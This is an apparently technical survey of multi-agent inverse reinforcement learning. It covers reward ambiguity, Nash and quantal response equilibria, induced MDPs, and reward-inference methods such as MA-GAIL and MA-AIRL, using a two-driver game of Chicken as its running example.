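# Markov Games and Single-Agent Reductions in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning

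## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what changes when several agents act?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an agent's behaviour, called demonstrations, to infer a reward function (a numerical score for states and actions) under which that behaviour would be at least roughly optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, finding good behaviour for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two reasons to study IRL: a machine could learn a skill from an expert's example, and a scientist could find out which reward a natural system optimises.

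Much of the behaviour people want to explain involves several agents acting at once, such as drivers at a junction or bidders in an auction. How good an action is for one agent then depends on what the others do. An observer can model the interaction as a Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward function. Alternatively, the observer can use a single-agent reduction, which replaces the multi-agent inference problem with one or more problems that each have a single decision maker. Both approaches build on the single-agent theory and inherit its difficulties.

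### Rewards from one agent's behaviour

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the expected value of

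R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, is worth 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as a map from a policy to the set of all reward functions under which that policy achieves the maximum return. This set is always large, and it includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy then has return zero and is therefore optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with no preferences may do anything, including what an agent with a non-constant reward would do. Their definition of successful identification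 therefore covers only agents whose reward is not constant, and allows the algorithm to return any answer for the others.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards in order to speed up learning. Take any bounded function Φ that assigns a number (a potential) to each state, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

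Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The step at time t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ), and the next step contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) plus a new term. The remaining amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the optimal policies stay optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, along with a converse that any other transformation, apart from positive rescaling, may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the MDP. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps around a cycle can still carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise their discounted sum by repeating the cycle.

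A shaped reward can be misleading even when it predicts behavior correctly. Suppose a driver starts far from home, can move to a point near home, and from there can wait or arrive. The true reward is 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 at the near point and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then +4.5 for getting near, −0.5 for each step of waiting there and −4 for arriving. Driving home without waiting has a return of 0.9 under both rewards (4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one), and waiting one step reduces both returns to 0.81. An observer who recovered the shaped reward would predict the driver's behavior perfectly but would wrongly conclude that the driver likes getting near home and dislikes arriving.

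Ng and Russell proposed resolving this ambiguity with heuristics that pick, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse policies. Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead assumes a noisy agent whose probability of following a trajectory grows exponentially with the trajectory's total reward. This usually rules out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would act at random and demonstrations usually show a pattern. It does not rule out shaping, which adds the same constant to the total reward of every trajectory from a given start and so does not change their probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which reward functions are consistent with the data, instead of adding assumptions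 until only one remains. How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any shaped version of the true reward is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same MDP.

### From one agent to a Markov game

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the MDP to n agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. There is still one set of states, one discount factor and one distribution over starting states, but each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s). At every step all agents act at once, and their choices form the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and each agent's reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) depend on the whole joint action. A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state and a single step is a matrix game, also called a normal-form game. The symbols a₋ᵢ and π₋ᵢ stand for the actions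 and policies of every agent except i.

The rewards of different agents can be related in any way. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss; in a common-payoff game, all agents share one reward; a general-sum game has no such restriction. In the inverse problem, the reward functions are unknown. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, starts from a Markov game in which everything except the rewards is specified. It aims to recover only a representative set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations, on the grounds that having several agents compounds the ambiguity of IRL.

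The running example is two drivers approaching the same crossing. Each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. In the table, the row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Row driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

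This game is called Chicken, and Fu and colleagues used it in their experiments. (Their printed table swaps the two payoffs in each unequal pair; the version here follows their description in words.) Chicken is a Markov game with one state and one step, so discounting has no effect.

The row driver has no optimal policy in this game, because going straight is better against a driver who swerves but disastrous against one who does not. In general, agent i's expected return Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) depends on every agent's policy, so agent i has nothing to maximise until the others' policies are given. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a solution concept from game theory therefore has to replace the notion of optimality used in MDPs. The observer now looks for rewards that make the policies an equilibrium, rather than rewards that make each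 policy optimal on its own.

### Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Formally, for every agent i, every alternative policy πᵢ′ and every state,

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

The crossing has two equilibria in pure (deterministic) policies. In one, the row driver goes straight and the column driver swerves. The row driver would fall from +1 to 0 by swerving, and the column driver would fall from −1 to −10 by going straight, so neither has a reason to change. In the other, the roles are reversed and the same reasoning applies. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could gain 1 by going straight.

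There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Let q be the probability that the column driver swerves. The row driver then expects a payoff of −(1 − q) from swerving and q − 10(1 − q) from going straight. A driver randomises only when the two are equal, so 9(1 − q) = q and q = 0.9. By symmetry, the row driver also swerves with probability 0.9. Each driver expects a payoff of −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred.

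All optimal policies of a single-agent MDP have the same return, and at least one of them is deterministic. But in the crossing, the same payoffs support three equilibria, worth +1, −1 and −0.1 to the row driver. An observer who knew the rewards perfectly would therefore still not know which behaviour to expect, and the demonstrations will normally come from only one of the equilibria.

The ambiguities of the single-agent case also remain when several agents act. If every agent's reward is zero, every set of policies is an equilibrium. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even when each agent i has a different potential Φᵢ. The proof follows the single-agent pattern. Shaping lowers agent i's value for every joint action in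 state s by Φᵢ(s), so no comparison between actions changes. The paper also showed that the potential form is necessary, because for any other added transition reward one can construct a game whose equilibria change. An observer of n agents therefore faces n independent shaping ambiguities, even before considering strategic difficulties.

Inferred rewards and learned policies are rarely exact, so researchers need a measure of distance from equilibrium. The usual one is the Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone:

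Nash gap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ].

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When both drivers swerve, it is 1. When both go straight, it is 9, since either could swerve and get −1 instead of crashing. When both toss a fair coin, each expects −2.5 and could get −0.5 by always swerving, so the gap is 2. The literature uses several names and variants for this quantity. Fu and colleagues call it regret, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) notes that one may also add up the agents' possible gains instead of taking the largest, as the formula above does. The paper objects that both versions measure what an agent could gain if everyone else kept their strategies fixed, when in practice the others may react to the change.

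### Quantal response equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes that agents never choose an inferior action. People do, and a model that gives such actions zero probability cannot accommodate a single recorded mistake. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 for this reason. Each agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, according to a softmax:

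πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) / λ) / Σ_b exp(Qᵢ(s, b) / λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b of agent i. Here Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the long-run value to agent i of taking action aᵢ, averaged over what the others do in that state. Since the others' policies have the same form and depend in turn on πᵢ, the equations for all agents must hold together, and a set of policies that satisfies them is a QRE. The same formula results if each agent maximises its return plus λ times the entropy (the randomness) of its policy, which is why Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, speak of entropy-regularised games and λ is the regularisation strength. As λ approaches zero the agents approach exact best responses, and as λ grows they approach uniform randomness. Notation differs here in a way that can trip up a reader: in Yu and colleagues the letter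 λ stands for the inverse quantity, so that a large λ there means a highly rational agent.

A QRE is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original rewards. In the crossing, the QRE conditions reduce to one equation per driver. If the other driver swerves with probability q, the expected reward for swerving exceeds that for going straight by 9 − 10q, so the log-odds of swerving are (9 − 10q)/λ. When λ = 3, the only solution is for both drivers to swerve with probability about 0.68. They swerve less than at the mixed Nash equilibrium and crash about ten times as often, and the Nash gap of this behaviour is about 0.72.

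Freihaut and Ramponi adopt the QRE partly because, in their account, entropy regularisation yields a unique equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to determine which one the agents are playing. In the crossing, however, the equilibrium is unique only for λ above roughly 2. At λ = 1 there are three equilibria: one in which both drivers swerve with probability 0.78, one in which the row driver swerves with probability 0.998 and the column driver with probability 0.27, and one with those last two probabilities swapped. As λ shrinks further, the three converge on the three Nash equilibria. Noise strong enough to leave only one equilibrium also makes the drivers crash often, and whether real agents are that noisy is an empirical question.

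### One agent's view: the induced MDP

Nearly every link between Markov games and single-agent methods goes through one construction. Fix the policies of all agents except i. What remains is an MDP for agent i, the induced MDP, which Fu and colleagues define by averaging over the others' actions:

T^π₋ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

R^π₋ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

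The first line gives the transitions that agent i experiences when the other agents' behaviour is treated as part of the environment. The second gives the opponent-averaged reward, which depends on agent i's action but not on the other agents' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are each optimal in their own induced MDP, and the Nash gap is the largest shortfall from optimality across these MDPs. At a QRE, each policy is the softmax solution of its induced MDP.

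The averaging discards information, as the crossing example shows. If the column driver always swerves, the row driver's opponent-averaged reward is 0 for swerving and +1 for going straight, and neither number depends on the crash payoff. If the column driver always goes straight, the two rewards are −1 and −10. At the mixed equilibrium both are −0.1, so the row driver faces a constant reward, the degenerate case that Amin and Singh had to exclude. The row driver's induced problem therefore can't explain why the row driver swerves with probability 0.9. The column driver's payoffs determine that probability, because it must leave the column driver indifferent between swerving and going straight.

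The induced MDP is also valid only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes treating other agents as part of the environment as a structural analogy, a weaker link between games and MDPs than one that holds by definition or theorem. The analogy is exact under this condition but fails when the other agents are learning, because the transitions and rewards that agent i faces then change as the others adapt. A recording of agents whose behaviour has stabilised meets the condition, but a forecast of how they would respond to a new agent may not.

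The phrase "single-agent" covers at least four different reductions in this literature:

- The observer models one agent of interest and folds all the others into the environment, which amounts to IRL in that agent's induced MDP.
- The observer does the same for every agent in turn and collects n separately inferred rewards, as Fu and colleagues do in their algorithm.
- The observer treats the group as one controller that picks joint actions for a shared reward, which for a common-payoff game preserves the best achievable value but, as Garrido-Merchán notes, loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions the agents would each select on their own.
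- The observer studies one representative member of a very large population, who responds to the distribution of everyone else's behaviour; *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) infers a single individual reward in this way, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) notes that under standard assumptions the resulting equilibrium approximates a Nash equilibrium when the population is finite but large.

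## How do Markov-game methods infer several reward functions at once?

Most methods for inferring rewards in a Markov game use two nested loops, or avoid the hardest step of that procedure. The observer guesses a reward function for each agent, solves the resulting game for an equilibrium in the inner loop, and compares the equilibrium behaviour with the demonstrations. The outer loop adjusts the guesses until the two match.

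### Guess, solve, compare, adjust

Suppose an observer of the crossing knows every payoff except that of a crash, assumes that the drivers play a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 3, and has recorded crashes in 10% of encounters. The observer first guesses a crash payoff of −5. In the equilibrium of that game, each driver swerves with probability 0.59, and they crash in 17% of encounters. This rate is too high, so the observer lowers the guess to −10. Each driver then swerves with probability 0.68, and the observer stops searching because the predicted crash rate matches the recorded 10%.

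A single crash rate can determine only one unknown number. For larger problems, maximum-entropy methods usually write each agent's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal or closeness to another car. The observer then looks for the weights by comparing the average feature values in the demonstrations with those the equilibrium would produce.

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, apply this scheme to agents with continuous states and controls, such as cars in traffic. Each agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. In what they call an entropic cost equilibrium, every agent i follows

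πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(−Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)),

where Q̄ᵢ is agent i's expected cost from now to the end of the run if it takes action aᵢ in state s, averaged over the other agents' policies. This carries the quantal response equilibrium over to continuous actions, with λ fixed at 1. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a weight for every feature in each agent's cost.
2. Compute policies that form an entropic cost equilibrium under those weights.
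3. Work out the average feature values that these policies would produce.
4. Compare them with the averages in the demonstrations, and change the weights to close the gap.

Computing the equilibrium is the hard part. When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, Mehr and colleagues compute it exactly with a Riccati recursion, a calculation already used in single-agent control that works backwards from the last step. For other dynamics, they approximate the game repeatedly and find policies that form only a local equilibrium. This matters when a game has several equilibria. In the crossing at λ = 1, for example, a solver could return the equilibrium in which the row driver usually goes straight while the demonstrators play the reverse. Comparing the solver's equilibrium with the demonstrations would then move the payoff estimates away from the truth, even if they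 were already correct.

Control engineers had already applied the maximum-entropy principle in this setting. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave separate methods for players who cooperate and for players in a Nash equilibrium. *MPOGames* (2022) restated the entropic cost equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium among agents who each minimise expected cost minus an entropy bonus weighted by 1/β. Here β is a rationality coefficient and corresponds to 1/λ.

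### Writing the equilibrium as constraints

Checking that given policies form an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. An observer who already knows the agents' policies can therefore skip the inner loop that solves for an equilibrium and search directly among the rewards under which those policies form one.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, used this approach for two players with opposite rewards, so that r₂ = −r₁ and only one function is unknown. They assume that both players follow minimax policies, which maximize each player's worst-case return and form a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game. A companion paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), states that the model also assumes each player knows the other's rewards perfectly.

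The method is Bayesian and starts with a Gaussian prior over rewards, with mean μ (the best guess before seeing any play) and covariance C (the uncertainty in each entry and the correlations between entries). The likelihood is 1 if the observed policies are the unique minimax policies for a reward, and 0 if they are not minimax policies for it. The most probable reward given the policies is therefore the compatible reward closest to μ, with distance measured using C.

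The compatible rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Suppose there are N states and M actions per player, and write a player's reward as a vector r with one entry for every state and joint action, NM² entries in all. The derivation uses three matrices:

- B averages such a vector over the observed policies, state by state.
- G holds the transition probabilities between states under those policies.
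- P holds the transition probabilities from every state and joint action.

The value of each state is then V = (I − γG)⁻¹Br, and the long-run value of each joint action is

Q = r + γPV = Dr, with D = I + γP(I − γG)⁻¹B.

The policies and transitions are given, so the observer knows every entry of D. Let B_a₁ average over play in which player 1 always chooses action a₁ and player 2 keeps to the observed policy. Player 1 gains nothing from a₁ in any state exactly when (B_a₁ − B)Dr₁ ≤ 0, an inequality that is linear in the unknown rewards.

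Outside zero-sum games, the likelihood is hard to specify because a reward function may have several equilibria and nothing fixes how probable each one is. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) addresses this by assuming that the players have agreed on one of five more specific solution concepts. One of these, the utilitarian correlated equilibrium, lets the players coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent gains by disobeying its own signal. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The last column below applies each concept to the crossing.

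| Solution concept | Requirement | In the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | The joint action maximises the sum of the players' rewards | Every joint action except the crash, all with a sum of 0 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which no player loses if the other deviates | None |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which every player gets its highest possible payoff | None |
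| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest sum | Several, including any lottery between the two pure Nash equilibria |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest sum | Both pure Nash equilibria |

Lin and colleagues state that the three utilitarian concepts always exist and are unique. In the crossing example, the sum of the rewards is unique but the behaviour is not, because several joint actions reach the same sum.

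For the adversarial equilibrium the full optimisation problem is to choose r₁ and r₂ so as to minimise

½ (r₁ − μ₁)ᵀ C₁⁻¹ (r₁ − μ₁) + ½ (r₂ − μ₂)ᵀ C₂⁻¹ (r₂ − μ₂)

subject to, for every action a₁ of player 1 and every action a₂ of player 2,

(B_a₁ − B) D r₁ ≤ 0
(B_a₂ − B) D r₂ ≤ 0
(B_a₁ − B) D r₂ ≥ 0
(B_a₂ − B) D r₁ ≥ 0.

The first two lines are the Nash condition, which requires that neither player gains by deviating. The other two require that neither player loses when the opponent deviates. Setting r₂ = −r₁ reduces the four lines to two, which are the constraints of the zero-sum method. The problem is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. The problems for the cooperative strategy and the coordination equilibrium have the same objective and differ only in their constraints.

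The estimate depends heavily on the prior. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all four lines, so a prior with mean zero returns zero. (Strictly, the likelihood excludes that answer, because the observed policies are not the unique equilibrium when all rewards are zero, but the inequalities do not enforce uniqueness.) The crossing example shows how little the Nash condition contributes. Suppose the row driver always swerves and the column driver always goes straight. Only two inequalities then constrain the eight unknown payoffs: the row driver prefers swerving to a crash, and the column driver prefers going straight to both drivers swerving. If the prior mean already satisfies both, the demonstrations do not change the estimate from the prior mean. In the zero-sum paper's soccer example, the weakest priors gave rewards with which an agent had no chance of winning.

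For the utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria, Lin and colleagues know of no linear conditions that single out the equilibrium with the highest sum. They drop the Bayesian objective and solve a linear programme instead. It keeps the ordinary equilibrium constraints and maximises, summed over states,

V(s) − κ (y(s) − V(s)),

plus regularisation terms. V(s) is the two players' total value under the observed policies. The programme sets y(s) to the most they could reach together by coordinating on one joint action in state s and then returning to those policies. The second term thus penalises rewards under which the pair leaves a lot of joint value unclaimed, with κ as the weight of the penalty. Without the first term, zero rewards would be optimal. Doubling every reward doubles both terms, and also doubles the sparsity penalty that the paper suggests, so the observer has to limit the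 size of the rewards in some other way. The approach is a heuristic. The theorem behind it compares different equilibria of one game, whereas the programme compares different rewards for one observed equilibrium. Unless the penalty falls to zero, the observed equilibrium need not be the best one under the inferred rewards.

All five methods require that the observer knows, or can accurately estimate, both the players' policies and the solution concept. Lin and colleagues add that the observer cannot work out the solution concept from the players' actions. At the crossing, one driver swerving while the other goes straight is consistent with two selfish drivers in a Nash equilibrium and with two cooperative drivers maximising their total payoff. The same recording leads to different rewards under these two assumptions, because the Nash equilibrium constrains each driver's payoffs separately,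 while cooperation constrains only the sums.

### One discriminator per agent

A table with NM² entries per player suits a small grid but not cars with continuous positions and speeds, and the constraints also require known transition probabilities. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid both requirements with neural networks and a simulator in which the learner can try out its policies. They extend a single-agent method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, which borrows its structure from the generative adversarial networks that produce synthetic images. The policies of all agents together form the generator, which produces behaviour. Each agent i also has a discriminator Dᵢ(s, aᵢ), a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations. Training alternates between two updates:

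- It adjusts the discriminators to raise the average of Σᵢ log Dᵢ over the demonstrations plus the average of Σᵢ log(1 − Dᵢ) over the generated behaviour.
- It adjusts each policy by reinforcement learning, with a high reward wherever that agent's discriminator mistakes generated behaviour for a demonstration.

(The paper prints the objective with the two labels swapped, which doesn't affect the method.) The method still follows the loop of guess, solve, compare and adjust, with the discriminators serving as temporary rewards, but it never runs the inner loop to an equilibrium. The policies take a small step after each small change to the rewards, and the policies and rewards converge together if training goes well.

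Song and colleagues define multi-agent IRL as the search for rewards that maximise a sum over agents. Each agent's term is its return under the demonstrators' policies minus the best return, with an entropy bonus, that it could get while all the other demonstrators kept their policies. Finding that best return means solving the agent's induced MDP, which requires a new policy for the agent to interact with the other demonstrators' policies. The observer has only recordings of those policies, so the practical algorithm lets the learned policies interact with one another and matches the states and actions of the group as a whole. They prove that the demonstrators' policies solve both the original problem and the practical version when the entropy bonus is removed. With the bonus, their result covers only the original problem, and only if the equilibrium is unique.

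Prior knowledge about how the agents relate enters through the discriminators, and there are three variants:

- In the centralised variant the agents share one reward, so all discriminators must agree. This amounts to single-agent imitation of a joint policy.
- The decentralised variant places no restriction on the rewards. Each discriminator sees only its own agent's observations and actions, and affects the others only through the environment.
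- The zero-sum variant covers two agents with opposite rewards. A demonstrator at a minimax equilibrium does at least as well against a learned opponent as against the other demonstrator, and a learned policy does no better than the demonstrator it replaces. The discriminator uses this ordering: it assigns agent 1 high rewards where a demonstrator plays agent 1 against a learned agent 2, and low rewards where the roles are reversed.

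This method learns policies, which is a serious drawback for an observer who wants the reward functions. As the policies improve, the reward signal used to train them becomes less informative. If training succeeds, generated and recorded behaviour look alike, and no discriminator can do better than output 0.5 for every state and action. Yu and colleagues point out that no reward function can then be extracted from the discriminator.

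### Recovering rewards by adversarial training

Multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL), which Yu and colleagues proposed a year later, changes the discriminator so that training yields a reward function. The method is derived from maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most probable. A quantal response equilibrium does not give this likelihood directly, because it defines the policies only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations. Yu and colleagues therefore introduce the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which defines behaviour as the result of a random process.

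In a one-step game, the process starts from any joint action. The agents then take turns. Agent i looks at the others' current actions and redraws its own with probability

P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/λ) / Σ_b exp(rᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)/λ).

If this is repeated for long enough, each joint action occurs with a fixed frequency, whatever the starting point. These frequencies are the equilibrium. In a game with several steps, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards, using long-run values in place of immediate rewards. The paper sets λ to 1 throughout.

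Each agent here responds to the others' actions, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium it responds to their policies. In the crossing at λ = 1, the process settles into a distribution where each driver swerves alone in 42% of encounters, both swerve in 16%, and they crash in about one in 19,000. In the symmetric quantal response equilibrium at the same λ, they crash in about one in 20, because neither can react to what the other is doing. If an observer saw that rate of one in 20, wrongly assumed the best-response process, and fitted only the crash payoff, they would estimate it at about −3 instead of −10. Mehr and colleagues draw the same contrast, stressing that actions in their own equilibrium are independent. Which assumption fits depends on whether the real agents can watch and adjust to one another before they commit.

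In general the long-run frequencies have no closed formula, so the observer can't maximise the likelihood directly. The softmax rule for each single agent is explicit, however. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the log-probability of a joint action with the sum

Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s),

which statisticians call a pseudolikelihood. Take an encounter in which the row driver swerved and the column driver went straight. Under the true payoffs, the row driver swerves with probability 0.9999 given that the column driver goes straight, and the column driver goes straight with probability 0.73 given that the row driver swerves. The pseudolikelihood is the product, 0.73, while the true probability of the joint action is 0.42. It isn't a probability of the data, but it is easy to compute and can still have its maximum in the right place. In a one-step game each agent's reward appears only in that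 agent's term, so the sum even splits into one problem per agent. These problems keep the others' recorded actions, unlike the opponent-averaged reward, and the crash payoff therefore stays in them.

The paper's consistency theorem assumes that the demonstrations are independent samples from this equilibrium. Under that assumption, as the number of demonstrations grows, the condition for a maximum of the pseudolikelihood has a solution that approaches the maximiser of the true likelihood. Training may not find that solution, because the condition may have others. The proof also requires the long-run frequencies to match the softmax rules that generated them. The match is exact if all agents share one reward, and also in the crossing. For other games, the paper cites statistical results under which the two are nearly consistent.

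To avoid summing over all possible trajectories, MA-AIRL optimises an approximation of the pseudolikelihood with adversarial training. Each agent has a policy qᵢ and a discriminator of the form

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

The discriminator learns only fᵢ and takes qᵢ from the current policy. The policy's reward is log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), which simplifies to fᵢ(s, a) − log qᵢ(aᵢ | s). Maximising the average of this reward means maximising the average of fᵢ plus the policy's entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. When the policies match the demonstrations, Dᵢ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this implies fᵢ = log qᵢ, so fᵢ is still higher for the actions the agent prefers even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policies from the demonstrations.

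At that point fᵢ approximates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. An advantage mixes immediate reward with expected future value. MA-AIRL separates them by giving fᵢ the structure

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s),

where gᵢ is the reward estimate and hᵢ is a potential that can absorb shaping. In the single-agent version of the method, g and h recover the true reward and the value function up to a constant under suitable assumptions, chiefly that the true reward depends on the state alone. Yu and colleagues prove no such result for several agents. They claim a closer linear correlation with the true rewards, and their experiments measure that correlation.

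The implementation is also narrower than the theory. The derivation makes fᵢ a function of the joint action, but the printed algorithm gives the discriminator only the state, agent i's own action and the next state. A reward estimate gᵢ(s, aᵢ) could not represent the crash payoff in the crossing, which depends on both drivers' actions. This limitation probably matters less in the simulated experiments, because the state includes the other agents' positions. The learned policies also choose actions independently of one another given the state, so they could not reproduce the correlated behaviour that the best-response process generates in the crossing.

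### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps these components but changes what the observer must know or assume. *MA-UITD*, from October 2026, removes the need for a simulator by inferring a reward for each agent from recorded data alone. To narrow down the possible answers, it considers only rewards that depend on the state a transition leads to. It could not handle the crossing as a one-step game unless the crash counted as a separate state.

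*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) builds on a version of the adversarial discriminator adapted to very large populations. That version replaces the n separate functions with a single learned function f(s, a, μ), where μ is the population's distribution over states. The observer estimates μ from the demonstrations and holds it fixed during training. This removes the circular part of the equilibrium calculation, in which individual behaviour and the population distribution determine each other.

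A paper with "multi-agent" in its title may infer only one reward function. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a Markov game but looks for a single reward under which the joint policy is optimal. Under this report's definitions, it is a single-agent reduction that treats the group as the decision maker.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) makes the observer a player in the game. This player, the learner, knows its own reward function and infers that of the other player, the expert, from trajectories of their interaction. It must also compute a policy for interacting with the expert. The learner therefore infers only one reward function instead of two, but its own behaviour affects the data it learns from.

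Yu et al. and Mehr et al. both fix the agents' rationality in advance. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the harder problem of inferring rewards and rationality jointly in competitive games. Behaviour alone cannot fully determine both, because the softmax depends only on the ratio of value to λ. Doubling all rewards and λ together leaves every policy unchanged, so some convention has to set the scale.

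An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, replace the equilibrium itself. They study agents who are still learning, and infer a shared payoff rule, such as a platform's hidden bonus scheme, that turns each joint action into a payoff for every agent. The method assumes that each agent keeps a score for each of its actions and updates all of them after every round:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + α uᵢ(·, a₋ᵢ(t)).

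Here α is a learning rate, and uᵢ lists the payoff agent i would have received under the candidate rule for each possible action, given what the others actually did. For instance, if the column driver went straight, the row driver's scores for swerving and going straight move towards −1 and −10, whichever the row driver chose. A softmax of the scores, with some random exploration, gives the probability of the agent's next recorded action. The fitting procedure adjusts the payoff rule, typically a neural network, to make the whole recorded sequence as probable as possible. The inner loop therefore replays a learning process instead of solving a game, and the observer has to assume a learning rule, whereas the other methods assume a solution concept.

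## How can the problem be split into one single-agent problem per agent?

If the observer holds the observed policies fixed, they do not have to compute an equilibrium and can solve the problem one agent at a time. For each agent, they only need to find a reward function under which that agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' fixed policies.

### One condition per agent

A Nash equilibrium requires Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i. The condition for agent i contains everyone's policies but only agent i's reward. If the rewards are known and the policies are not, the unknown policies tie the conditions together. Song and colleagues accordingly define the search for an equilibrium as a single optimisation over all policies, with a constraint for every agent, state and action. In the inverse problem the policies are given, and nothing ties the conditions together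 any more. The feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium, is therefore a product:

F(π) = F₁(π) × F₂(π) × … × Fₙ(π).

Fᵢ(π) is the set of rewards that make πᵢ optimal in agent i's induced MDP. The observer may combine any reward in F₁(π) with any reward in F₂(π).

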